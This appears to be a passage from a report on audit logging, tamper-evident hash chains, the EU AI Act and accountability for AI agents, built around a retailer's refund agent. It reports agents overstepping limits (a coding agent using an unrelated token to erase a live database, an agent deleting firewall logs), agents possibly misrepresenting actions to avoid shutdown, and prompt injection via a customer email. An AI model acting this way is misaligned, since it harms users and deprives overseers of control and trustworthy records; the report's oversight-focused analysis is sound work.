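The proposition is slightly stricter than an auditor would be. If some of the refunds had been below $100, an auditor could have cleared them without an approval field, because the approval rule doesn't apply to refunds that small. But without that field, an auditor can't tell whether the refunds that needed approval received it.

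Reconstruction can fill some gaps in the log after the event. Nian and colleagues tested a method called implicit execution tracing, which hides a statistical signal in the text each agent writes so that somebody with the right key can work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 22% to 24%, although the methods they compared it with reached at most 4%. The deployer also has to plant the signal in advance, which is much harder than adding an approval field to the log, and the signal doesn't show who approved a payment.

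The retailer should therefore write its policies first, list the fields each one needs, and then configure the log. Many teams will be tempted to configure the log first and accept whatever the platform records by default.

### A log entry for one refund

Suppose a customer returns a coffee machine that cost $140. The refund agent requests $155 because it included the delivery charge, and a policy check blocks the payment. The agent then requests $140, and the approval gate holds the request until a staff member approves it. The first payment attempt times out, the second succeeds, and a sub-agent emails the customer.

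Each of these steps gets its own entry. The entry for the successful payment might look like this.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | run-88213, shared by every agent and tool involved |
| Entry and phase | Entry 7, payment, second attempt |
| Time | 10:09:45 |
| Agent | refund-agent-03 |
| Person represented | The refunds manager, by staff number, with a reference to the credential |
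| Request from | The customer, by account number, through support ticket 3316 |
| Tool and full input | Payment service: order 5301, $140, card ending 4417 |
| Source of the input | The order record returned in entry 2 |
| Policy decision | Allowed under refund rules, version 12 |
| Approval | Staff number, 10:09:41, and the hash of the exact request |
| Earlier attempts | Entry 3: $155, blocked by the price rule; entry 6: $140, timed out |
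| Result | Paid, with the payment service's transaction number |
| Versions | Model, prompt and payment tool |

Much of this follows the formal model in *Auditable Agents*, where each step has a type, an input, an output, a time and a context, which holds details such as the approval state and the chain of callers. The remaining fields are tailored to the refund agent.

The source of the input matters greatly in the lamp case. Nian and colleagues note that a typical trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer the connection. If the entry for the email pointed to the order record that supplied the address, the retailer could find the mix-up quickly. It could also search for any other emails whose address came from the wrong customer's record.

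The log should record blocked attempts because they show how the agent behaves when it meets a limit. One blocked request for $155 looks like an honest mistake about delivery charges, but thirty for slightly different amounts look like an agent, or an attacker, searching for the highest amount that will pass. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to prioritize reviewing cases where a safeguard intervened or a person refused an action. Some tools make this review difficult. According to Nian and colleagues, AgentSpec and AGrail, which check agents' actions while the agents are running, hold the history in memory and don't keep a lasting audit record.

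A $140 payment that times out may still have gone through, so if the agent retries it, the customer could receive $280. If the log records both attempts and both replies, the retailer can compare them with the payment service's statement and recover the extra $140.

If the log records the model and prompt versions, the retailer can connect errors that otherwise look unrelated. If forty customers received someone else's details and all forty runs used a prompt that an engineer changed on Tuesday, the prompt is the obvious place to start. A prompt's version number is useful only if the retailer keeps the text of each version, and recording the model's name doesn't help if its developer changes the model without renaming it.

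Some log entries are not about a particular refund. The agencies recommend logging changes to identities and privileges, which for the retailer would include somebody raising the agent's refund limit from $100 to $500. Without that entry, an auditor might judge a $300 refund against the wrong limit.

Aegis, a tool built by some of the same researchers, already records much of this. It checks each tool call before it runs and stores the tool's name, the full input, the output, the time and the policy decision. It marks each call as allowed, blocked, pending or approved. It also records the session and the agent that made the call, but not the full chain of authority back to the person who granted it.

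### Whether ordinary monitoring tools are enough

Many companies already pay for observability tools that can record prompts and tool calls and usually link the steps of a run with a shared identifier. Engineers can often add fields to these tools. With fields for the approval, the policy version and the person represented, an ordinary trace would hold most of the entry above.

Nian and colleagues reply that observability tools don't address responsibility attribution or evidence integrity at all. Their evidence is fairly thin, resting largely on a 2024 survey of 17 tools by Dong, Lu and Zhu, who acknowledge that they may have missed links between steps. Nian and colleagues also rated each approach by what its paper specifies and did not examine commercial deployments, so some current products may do better.

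The reply is more convincing as a point about default settings. A team that monitors response times can get a good average from one trace in twenty, but an auditor checking a particular $85 refund needs the trace for that refund. Engineers may also be able to edit or delete monitoring data, which becomes a problem when one of them is responsible for the error. The retailer can probably collect the evidence with its existing tool, as long as it keeps the trace of every refund, adds the missing fields and sends a copy to storage that the engineers can't change.

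### A model's stated reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In the lamp case, the log might contain the sentence "The order total is $85, so I will refund $85." This may not be the actual reason for the refund.

The sentence is good evidence of what the model wrote before the payment. It also gives the engineers a lead, because it suggests that the agent was working from the wrong order record and had not mistyped the price. But the text may leave out whatever caused the request. If a hidden instruction in the customer's email had steered the agent towards $85, the model could have written the same sentence.

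The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. They still recommend monitoring agents' internal reasoning, but they also want systems that flag differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does, and independent monitoring that compares the agent's reports with system logs.

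An explanation the agent gives afterwards is even weaker. If the retailer asks the agent the next day why it refunded $85, the model usually knows only what somebody gives it in text about the original run, so it produces a plausible account from the same evidence the auditor already has.

References to sources help more, provided that the software around the model records them. The agencies note that an agent with access to tools may still draw on what its model learned in training, often with no sign of this in the output. They recommend requiring agents to show where the key parts of a response came from. A model can get such a reference wrong, so the software should log which order record the database returned.

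Engineers can also test an explanation by repeating the run with one thing changed. If they remove the stranger's order from the search results and the agent then almost never issues the $85 refund, the wrong record was probably the cause. They need many repetitions because the model's output varies, and even these show only what tends to cause the error, so they can't establish what happened that day. The retailer should keep the stated reasoning, label it as the model's own account, and not base a finding on it alone.

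### Scattered and oversized logs

When an agent issues a refund, the agent platform logs the model's steps, the order database logs a query, the payment service logs a transaction and the mail server logs a message. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when several agents share a task such as approving a payment, fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused an error. The agencies add that tools may operate outside what the agent system monitors.

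Without a shared identifier, an investigator has to match these records by time. That works when the agent handles three refunds a day, but at two hundred an hour, with clocks that differ by a few seconds, several emails could belong to the same payment. The agencies recommend a unified audit log for all exchanges between agents. The retailer can achieve much of this by passing the run identifier with every tool call and asking each system to store it. Outside companies may not agree to store it, and Nian and colleagues list combining partial records from several parties as an unsolved research problem.

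Logs can also record too much. The agencies warn that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of contextual data produce very large logs, much of which may be irrelevant to oversight. This is partly because the software typically sends the model the conversation so far at each step, so the log of a twenty-step run may store the same order record nearly twenty times.

The agencies ask for comprehensive logs but also for storage methods that limit their volume, and these aims conflict. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, with fields chosen to fit the policies. The retailer could store each prompt and order record once and refer to it in later entries. It could also keep payment and email entries in a separate, short, structured log, so that an auditor checking 1,000 refunds doesn't have to search through every draft the model wrote. If the retailer records selectively, however,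 a policy it writes later may need a field it didn't keep.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use.

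Article 12 lists no specific fields for most high-risk systems, so a provider might comply with a log too sparse to show whether some of a deployer's own policies were followed. It does set a minimum for one category of biometric systems, whose logs must show when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. That last item resembles the approval field in the refund example.

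Two further articles of the Act require companies to keep the logs. Article 19 applies to providers, which the Act defines as companies that develop a system or market it under their own name (SpringLex, *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, 2024). Article 26 applies to deployers (text published by activeMind.legal). Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a deployer's duty may cover very little if a platform provider holds the logs and the deployer can't obtain them. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary adds that deployers must monitor the system and inform providers and authorities of risks and incidents.

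None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26.

The new dates depend on the kind of system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products. For those products, the omnibus also allows limits on Articles 12 and 19 where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until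 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects. The provision doesn't cover Article 26, so deployers' duties don't change.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared and the rest are still in development. A provider preparing for Article 12 therefore has no finished harmonised standard for logging.

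The refund agent almost certainly falls outside these rules, because refunding a lamp is not a high-risk use and the agent is not a safety component of a regulated product. If the same retailer used an agent to shortlist job applicants, that agent would probably count as high-risk, and the logging duties would apply to it from December 2027.

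## How are logs protected and audited?

A log with every field filled in is still weak evidence if somebody could have changed it. Suppose the retailer's log shows a $30 refund for the broken lamp, but the customer's card statement shows $85. Either the agent platform recorded the wrong amount or somebody edited the entry after the complaint. The retailer needs to know which happened and be able to prove it to the customer and to the stranger whose address leaked.

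### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on a four-level scale.

| Level | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 0: none | Anyone who can write to the storage can change an entry without leaving a trace. |
| 1: append-only | The storage accepts new entries and refuses to delete or reorder old ones, but no cryptography ties the entries together. |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry has a hash that depends on the entries before it, so a change to one entry breaks the later links. |
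| 3: signed | The logging system also signs entries or batches with a private key, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the original system. |

Only two of the existing approaches compared offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Adding it seems to cause little delay. Aegis, the tool that checks each call before it runs, reaches level 3 and adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, including the policy check. A language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay.

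The log has to be protected already when the refund happens. If the retailer signs it the morning after the complaint, the signature can show that nobody has changed the log since that morning, but not whether someone changed it the night before.

### A worked hash chain

In a hash chain, the logging system computes each new hash from two things, the previous hash and the new entry:

hash of entry *i* = H(hash of entry *i* − 1, followed by entry *i*)

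H is usually SHA-256, a standard function whose output is too long to work through by hand. To show the principle, a toy version multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the main number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from a fixed value of 100.

| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer complains about order 5127 | 100 × 7 + 5127 = 5827 | 827 |
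| 2 | Agent looks up order 5172 | 827 × 7 + 5172 = 10961 | 961 |
| 3 | Agent refunds $85 | 961 × 7 + 85 = 6812 | 812 |
| 4 | Payment service returns transaction 3306 | 812 × 7 + 3306 = 8990 | 990 |
| 5 | Agent sends an email about order 5172 | 990 × 7 + 5172 = 12102 | 102 |

Now somebody changes the refund in entry 3 from $85 to $30. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 961 × 7 + 30 = 6757, so the hash should be 757, but the log contains 812. If the forger also replaces 812 with 757, the mismatch moves to entry 4, where the calculation now gives 605 and the log contains 990. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later hash.

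The toy version is too weak for real use. For example, changing $85 to $1,085 leaves the hash at 812. SHA-256 has so many possible outputs that finding a second entry with the same hash is impractical.

### What a hash chain can't detect

A chain covers only the events recorded in it. If the refund agent sends a second email through an unlogged connection, no entry exists and no link breaks. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore separates integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the entries, from completeness, meaning that every event has an entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

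A chain can also lose its newest entries without detection. If somebody deletes entries 4 and 5 from the example, the log ends at 812 and every remaining hash is still correct. Security researchers call this a truncation attack. It is useful to an intruder because the newest entries show the intrusion. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes Nitro, a logging system that counters the attack with secret keys that change over time and a verification tag that always reflects the latest content.

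Ordinary crashes have the same effect. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a service that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run and records each decision in a hash chain. In one configuration, the database confirmed a record before saving it to disk. When Shaw crashed the database, it lost the records of seven decisions that the service had already sent out, over five runs, and every chain still verified.

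In the normal configuration, the service saves the record first and returns no answer if it can't. Shaw ran this version 70 times with 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests, and every decision that reached a client was in the chain. The main drawback is speed. One organisation's chain sustained a median of 58.5 decisions per second on a laptop, which is ample for a retailer with two hundred refunds an hour. The retailer also has to accept that refunds stop when the log fails. By default, though, the product Shaw tested lets the call go ahead if the service gives no answer, and leaves a marker that a decision is missing. The retailer should change that setting for payments.

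Shaw also found that the service recorded 4,548 decisions whose answers reached the client after its two-second deadline, and 287 that never got an answer. An entry allowing an $85 refund therefore doesn't prove anyone paid it.

Finally, someone who controls the whole log can rewrite it. The forger in the example changes $85 to $30 and replaces the last three hashes with 757, 605 and 407, which makes the chain consistent again. Signatures prevent this only if the forger doesn't have the signing key. If one administrator at the retailer controls both the log and the key, even a level 3 log depends on that person's honesty.

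### Separating the log from the agent and the retailer

The refund agent should have no write access to its own log. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents to operating systems, points out that in current agent tools, the audited program often writes its own transcript to files that its tools can modify. An attacker who takes over such an agent can erase the evidence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the NCCoE, the NIST centre working on agent identity, wants logs that resist tampering by the agents.

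The retailer can put a separate service between the agent and its tools. This service writes each log entry under its own account, and the agent's credential gives no access to the storage. The agent should not even have permission to add entries, because it could add false ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this kind of isolation. They also want organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would have stopped the patching agent from deleting the firewall logs.

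This doesn't protect the log from the retailer's own staff. To do that, someone outside the company has to hold a checkpoint, which is the latest hash and the number of entries. If this witness holds "5 entries, 102", the rewritten chain fails because it ends in 407, and the shortened chain fails because it has three entries. The witness never sees a customer's name. A forger can still rewrite anything added since the last checkpoint, so hourly checkpoints leave up to an hour of entries exposed.

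*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes recording such hashes on a blockchain and keeping the sensitive records inside the organisation. It adds that trusted timestamping services or public transparency logs can do a similar job under different trust assumptions. A timestamping service is probably enough for a retailer.

A checkpoint doesn't reveal events that nobody logged. To find those, the retailer needs a second record, such as the payment service's statement or the mail gateway's delivery log. The agent must not write this record, and every relevant action must pass through the system that does. *Notarized Agents* (2026) has the receiving system sign a receipt for each action. The receipts are hard to forge, but whoever stores them could leave some out when the owner asks for them. The paper's remedies include downloading the entire log and submitting receipts to several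 independent logs.

### An implemented design

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) provides working code for a hash-chained log. Small add-ons to existing software capture events and send them to a text file, one per line. Each line contains a time, identifiers, details, the previous line's hash and its own SHA-256 hash. The first line has "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. A verification function recalculates the chain and reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch occurs.

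The most useful feature for the retailer is that managers can add their decisions to the same file, with a name and a reason. These include approvals and waivers (permissions to skip a normal control). If somebody raises the agent's limit from $100 to $500, the decision and the technical change appear in order in the file.

The design has two gaps for this purpose. Its built-in events mostly concern the life of a model, such as training and deployment, so the retailer would have to add refunds, retries and emails itself. Ojewale and colleagues also write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but Shaw's lost decisions show that replaying cannot confirm this for the newest entries. They suggest signatures and outside timestamps for stronger protection, but their demonstration code stores only the chain.

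### Auditing the lamp refund

The auditor first preserves the evidence. The retailer pauses automatic deletion for this run and copies the entries from the agent platform, the order database, the payment service and the mail server. It also saves the prompt, the model version, the policies in force that day and the email the customer forwarded. The auditor hashes each copy, notes who collected it and compares the log with the last outside checkpoint. If the error could happen again, the retailer suspends the agent's credential but keeps its stored data.

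Next, the auditor reconstructs the run by sorting the entries that share its run identifier. The entries show that the agent looked up order 5172 instead of 5127 and took both the $85 and the stranger's address from that record. The auditor then checks the log against the payment service's statement and the mail server's deliveries to find payments and emails that appear in only one place. A logged payment that is missing from the statement may never have happened, and the retailer didn't know about any delivered email that is missing from the log.

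The auditor then tests each policy separately.

| Policy | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $100 need approval | The payment was $85 | Complied |
| A refund must not exceed the price paid | The lamp cost $30 | Violated |
| Money must go back to the card used for the purchase | The card matches order 5127 | Complied |
| Refunds above $50 need a photo of the damage | The retailer deleted attachments after seven days and never logged them | Undecidable |
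| Names and addresses in an email must come from the recipient's own record | The address came from order 5172 | Violated |

To trace responsibility, the auditor works backwards from the payment. The refunds manager's credential authorised the agent, and the agent swapped two digits of the order number. But the order database returned a record that didn't belong to the customer, and the payment service didn't compare the refund with the price. Checking either the customer or the price would have limited the damage, so the auditor should find out who decided how those systems work. Ojewale and colleagues note that an audit trail proves the order of events but not that one event caused another, and Zhao adds that such a finding doesn't settle what anyone intended or who is legally responsible.

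The report gives the finding for each policy, the evidence behind it and how well the log was protected. If a policy is undecidable, the report names the missing record. The retailer then tells the stranger, adds the two checks and searches for other emails that contain another customer's address. If a log entry was wrong, the retailer adds a correction that refers to it and leaves the original unchanged. Somebody should also rerun the lamp complaint in a test system to confirm that the new checks work.

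### Auditing a general claim

Companies also make broad claims, such as "a person approves every refund above $100". Zhao argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would prove or disprove it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it is true.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm whose policy requires a person's prior approval for every external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed it in the chat window, but the authorisation server has no record of an approval. That email alone contradicts the firm's claim, provided that the server's log is complete. For another email, the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage, so the auditor can't tell whether anyone approved it. Supporting the claim takes far more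 work, because the auditor has to match every email that left the mail gateway with an earlier approval.

### Four kinds of audit

Investigating every transaction as thoroughly as the lamp refund would take too long, so the retailer needs several kinds of audit.

| Kind | Purpose | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Test every refund against rules that software can apply | Structured log fields, current policies and the payment service's records |
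| Routine sampling | Have a person review a selection of runs each week | Full runs in the sample, including emails, with unneeded personal details hidden |
| Incident investigation | Establish what happened in one case | Everything about the affected runs, plus the power to stop deletion and question staff |
| Outside audit | Give customers, regulators or business partners an independent finding | Exported logs, public keys and policies, checkpoints from the witness, and records directly from the payment service |

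Automatic checks would have caught the $85 refund within seconds, but they can't detect misleading emails. People reviewing a sample of cases can, but a sample can easily miss rare errors. If 10 of 1,000 refunds are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. So reviewers should add cases where a safeguard was triggered or a customer complained. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend combining human review with automated analysis.

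None of these auditors needs permission to change the log. An outside auditor should get the payment records from the payment service itself, because the retailer could edit its own copy. (Some outside audits of vendors lead to certificates, which mainly matter to a company choosing a platform.)

### What can be recovered when logs are missing

If the agent platform loses its log, the retailer can piece together much of the lamp refund from other records. The payment service has the amount and the time, the mail server may have the email, and the customer has a copy. But these records won't show which order the agent looked up or why.

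When several agents write one text, it may also be unclear which agent wrote which part. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents implicit execution tracing, the hidden-signal method mentioned earlier, for such cases. Each agent has a secret key that makes it slightly more likely to choose certain words. An auditor with a register of the keys later runs software that moves a window of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) along the text. The software scores each stretch against every key and marks a boundary where the best match changes. In the researchers' tests on two sets of maths problems, the hidden signal didn't significantly reduce accuracy.

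The researchers also gave a language model records of failed tasks and asked it which agent had caused each failure, which is harder than matching passages to agents. They did this first with the agents' names in the records and then without them. The model searched in three ways.

| Search method | Names present, with signal | Names removed, no signal | Names removed, with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
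| Read the whole record at once | 54.2% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Go through it step by step | 33.1% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Repeatedly halve it | 42.7% | 0% | 22.0% |

The signal clearly helps, but removing the names still reduced accuracy by between a third and just over half. Accuracy with the names present was 54% at best, so part of the problem is that the model was poor at finding the culprit. A method that is wrong three times out of four might suggest where to look, but it can't support a finding against anyone.

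The method also needs agents to cooperate, and the researchers didn't test it against someone who tries to remove or forge the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by about five percentage points. The method would help little with the lamp refund, because an order number is too short to carry a reliable signal and the agent can't change its digits. Keeping a second copy of the log would cost less and help far more.

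### Full records and data protection

The log of the lamp refund contains the stranger's address at least twice, once in the order record and once in the email. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete agent log can hold whole tasks, intermediate reasoning and personal data, which makes it an attractive target. Data protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges the conflict between complete logging and data protection but doesn't establish which remedies would keep the log good enough for an audit.

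Redaction is the simplest remedy, and it works best before the entry reaches the log. The retailer can replace each address with the number of the customer record it came from. An auditor can then check whether the address belonged to the recipient without reading it. If the retailer removed the address without recording anything in its place, the auditor could not make that check.

Later deletion is harder, because it breaks the hash chain. If the retailer erases an address from entry 5, the entry no longer matches its hash, just as if somebody had tampered with it. The retailer can avoid this by keeping personal data in a separate store and putting only a hash of it in the log, so that it can delete the data and leave the chain intact. But an attacker can work out an address from a plain hash by hashing every address in a city and comparing the results. The retailer should therefore add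 a random value to each address before hashing it, and delete that value along with the address.

*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of log entries by default and lets the owner reveal individual events. An outside auditor could then read the entry for the lamp refund without seeing other customers' complaints.

The retailer should also restrict who can read the log. Engineers can usually work with times, tool names and error codes, while an investigator needs the full text of a few runs. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording who looked at which evidence. They also warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers, which is a risk here because the approval entries show how quickly each employee approves refunds.

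Retention limits reduce how much can leak. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't apply to the refund agent, so the retailer can set its own limits within tax and consumer law. It could keep payment entries for as long as a customer can dispute a charge and delete the full text of emails after three months. It would have to suspend those limits for any run under investigation. Shorter periods leave more policies undecidable, as happened with the photo of the lamp. The retailer could have avoided that by logging that a photo existed before deleting it, which takes one field and no personal data.

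## Who answers for what an agent does?

The audit of the lamp refund found that the agent swapped two digits of an order number, refunded $85 for a $30 lamp and emailed a stranger's address. The audit didn't settle who is responsible, partly because that question combines four others.

The agent's error caused the harm, together with the missing checks in the order database and the payment service. The duty to prevent it still belonged to a person, because somebody at the retailer decided that the database would accept any order number from the agent. The accountable owner should explain the incident to the customer and the stranger and make sure the repair happens, even if another team designed the database. The retailer as a company will usually have to pay, at least at first.

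A company that treats what caused the harm and who was responsible for preventing it as one question can end its investigation too early. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a credential problem. It found a token for the company's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task and used it to erase the storage containing the live database. The agent caused the deletion, but somebody had a duty to keep a token that could delete live data out of files the agent could read.

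An agent can't take on any of the last three roles. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that employees act knowing they may lose their job or standing if they misuse authority. Engineers can retrain an agent or switch it off, but it has no career to protect, so that prospect doesn't restrain it the way the threat of dismissal restrains an employee. The people and companies around the agent bear the consequences.

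DeBardeleben also separates accountability from liability. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but it affects the agent only through what the company builds. If the retailer fears compensation claims but never adds a price check to the payment service, liability has no effect until after the wrong refund.

### A responsibility table for the refund agent

The retailer can write down who answers for what.

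| Role | Holder | Answers for | Powers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | The refunds manager | The agent's purpose and limits, and the explanation and repair after an incident | Read the logs, change the limits, pay for repairs, shut the agent down |
| Approver | A trained refunds clerk on each shift | The decision on each refund above $100 | See the order and the evidence, refuse, refer a case upwards |
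| Permission administrator | A named engineer in IT | A match between the agent's credentials and the limits the owner set | Grant and revoke credentials, on the owner's written request |
| Log keeper | A named member of the compliance team | Complete, protected and readable logs | Control the log storage, with no power over the agent or its refunds |
| Person who can stop it | The duty manager on each shift | A prompt halt when something looks wrong | Suspend the agent without asking anyone first |

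Each role needs a deputy, because the agent will keep paying refunds while its owner is on holiday.

Some of these roles shouldn't belong to the same person. A permission administrator who also approved refunds could raise the agent's limit to $500 and remove the need for most approvals. The log keeper should be independent of the other four, since the log contains evidence about all of them. DeBardeleben's rule for agents is that the process proposing an action should not be its only approver and auditor, and the rule applies equally well to people. A shop with three employees can't separate every role, but the owner could be the one who stops the agent, and the shop's outside accountant could keep the second copy of the log.

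The duty manager can sometimes restrict the agent instead of shutting it down. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report on agents to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, want controls that range from slowing an agent down, through pausing and isolating it, to ending it. These controls have to work from outside the agent's reasoning so that it can't interfere with them. If the refund agent starts paying unusual amounts at midnight, the duty manager could suspend payments and let it keep answering questions about deliveries. Stopping the agent doesn't bring back money it has already sent, so the owner still has to recover the $55 overpayment or write it off.

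Real companies divide the work differently. In a case study in IMDA's framework, the professional services firm PwC Singapore describes three agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and suitable human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, a development team builds, monitors and updates the system, and employees check each draft before using it. The case study doesn't name anyone who keeps the logs or can stop the agents. That matters less for drafts, which a person reads before use, than it would for an agent that makes payments.

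IMDA's illustration assigns duties to groups: leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build and test, security teams set minimum protections, and users follow the rules and report faults. This is a sensible start, but the retailer still has to name a person responsible for each duty.

The owner also needs the means to do the job. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most powerful models to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't cover retailers, but it is useful to check that their staff have the resources they need too. A refunds manager who can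 explain the lamp incident still can't prevent another one without the budget for a price check.

Customers also have to be able to reach a person. A name in an internal table is of little use to them if the only contact address leads back to the refund agent. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a chatbot customer to a person within 15 minutes or call the customer back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

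### Dividing duties between companies

IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Other companies have duties too. Version 1.5 of the framework distinguishes platform providers from system providers, which build the finished agent. A retailer that builds its refund agent on another company's platform is both system provider and deployer.

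Bengio and colleagues divide responsibility in more detail. The table below applies their division to the refund agent and adds the tool provider and the users. The tool provider's duties follow from IMDA's advice to enforce limits inside tools, and the users' duties come from IMDA's account of end users.

| Party | Main duties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model's origin and capabilities, and announce material changes | Warn customers before replacing the model |
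| Agent builder (platform provider, retailer or both) | Build permission checks, credentials, logging, approval screens and stop controls | Provide a working refund limit |
| Cloud platform | Isolate running agents and tie credentials to their proper environment | Make a stolen credential useless elsewhere |
| Tool provider | Enforce limits on each request and return accurate results | Refuse to pay more than the price |
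| Deployer | Set the limits, approval rules and logging to suit the task, and monitor the results | Set the limit to $100 and review exceptions |
| Staff who use the agent | Complete training, follow the rules and report faults | Report a refund that looks wrong |

Customers are users too, but they have few duties to the retailer beyond making honest complaints. IMDA puts the main duty on the deployer, which should give users enough information to hold it accountable.

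Responsibility often depends on whether the fault lies in how a control was built or how it was set. If the platform offers a check against the purchase price and the retailer leaves it off, the retailer has failed in its duty. If the retailer turns the check on and it doesn't work, the platform provider has failed. The customer can complain to the retailer in both cases and shouldn't have to find out who was at fault.

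Bengio and colleagues conclude that no single party controls every part of an agent system. The problem grows when agents from different companies interact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The retailer can stop its own email sub-agent, but if its refund agent has asked a courier's agent to collect a lamp, the retailer has to rely on the courier to stop the collection. On the open internet, there may be no one to contact about another agent. The responsibility table should therefore include a contact at each company whose agents the refund agent deals with, and the retailer should be wary of connecting the refund agent to agents that have no such contact.

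### Who pays when the agent is wrong?

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early and much-quoted decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could travel first and apply within 90 days, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights, applied in time and got no refund.

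Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, for a total of C$812.02.

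Evidence mattered a good deal. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The airline also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, although it was in the best position to do so. The tribunal therefore assumed that such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline, and used the figure Moffatt remembered from a phone call. A tribunal may make the same assumption about a retailer that can't produce the log of a disputed refund.

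The decision is a limited guide because it came from a small-claims tribunal, which other courts don't have to follow, and concerned wrong information rather than an action such as a payment. But a company would probably find it harder to deny responsibility for a payment its agent made with the company's credentials than for a statement on its website.

A later Chinese case had the opposite outcome. According to Sixth Tone, a news site, a man named Liang asked an AI system about a university in June 2025, and it invented a campus. When Liang produced proof, the system replied that it would compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and the law firm Gowling WLG reports that the judgment is final because neither side appealed. The court held that an AI system can't make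 legally binding promises itself and that the developer had not authorised it to make any on the company's behalf. The firm adds that Chinese courts ask whether the provider of such a system was at fault.

The two decisions can be reconciled. Neither treated the software as a person. Moffatt won because the airline had been careless with information its customers relied on, whereas part of Liang's claim depended on a promise the developer had never authorised. The refund agent is closer to the airline's chatbot, because the retailer deployed it to deal with customers. It also has express authority to pay them, so a confirmed $85 refund seems much easier to attribute to the retailer than the promise in Liang's case was to attribute to the developer.

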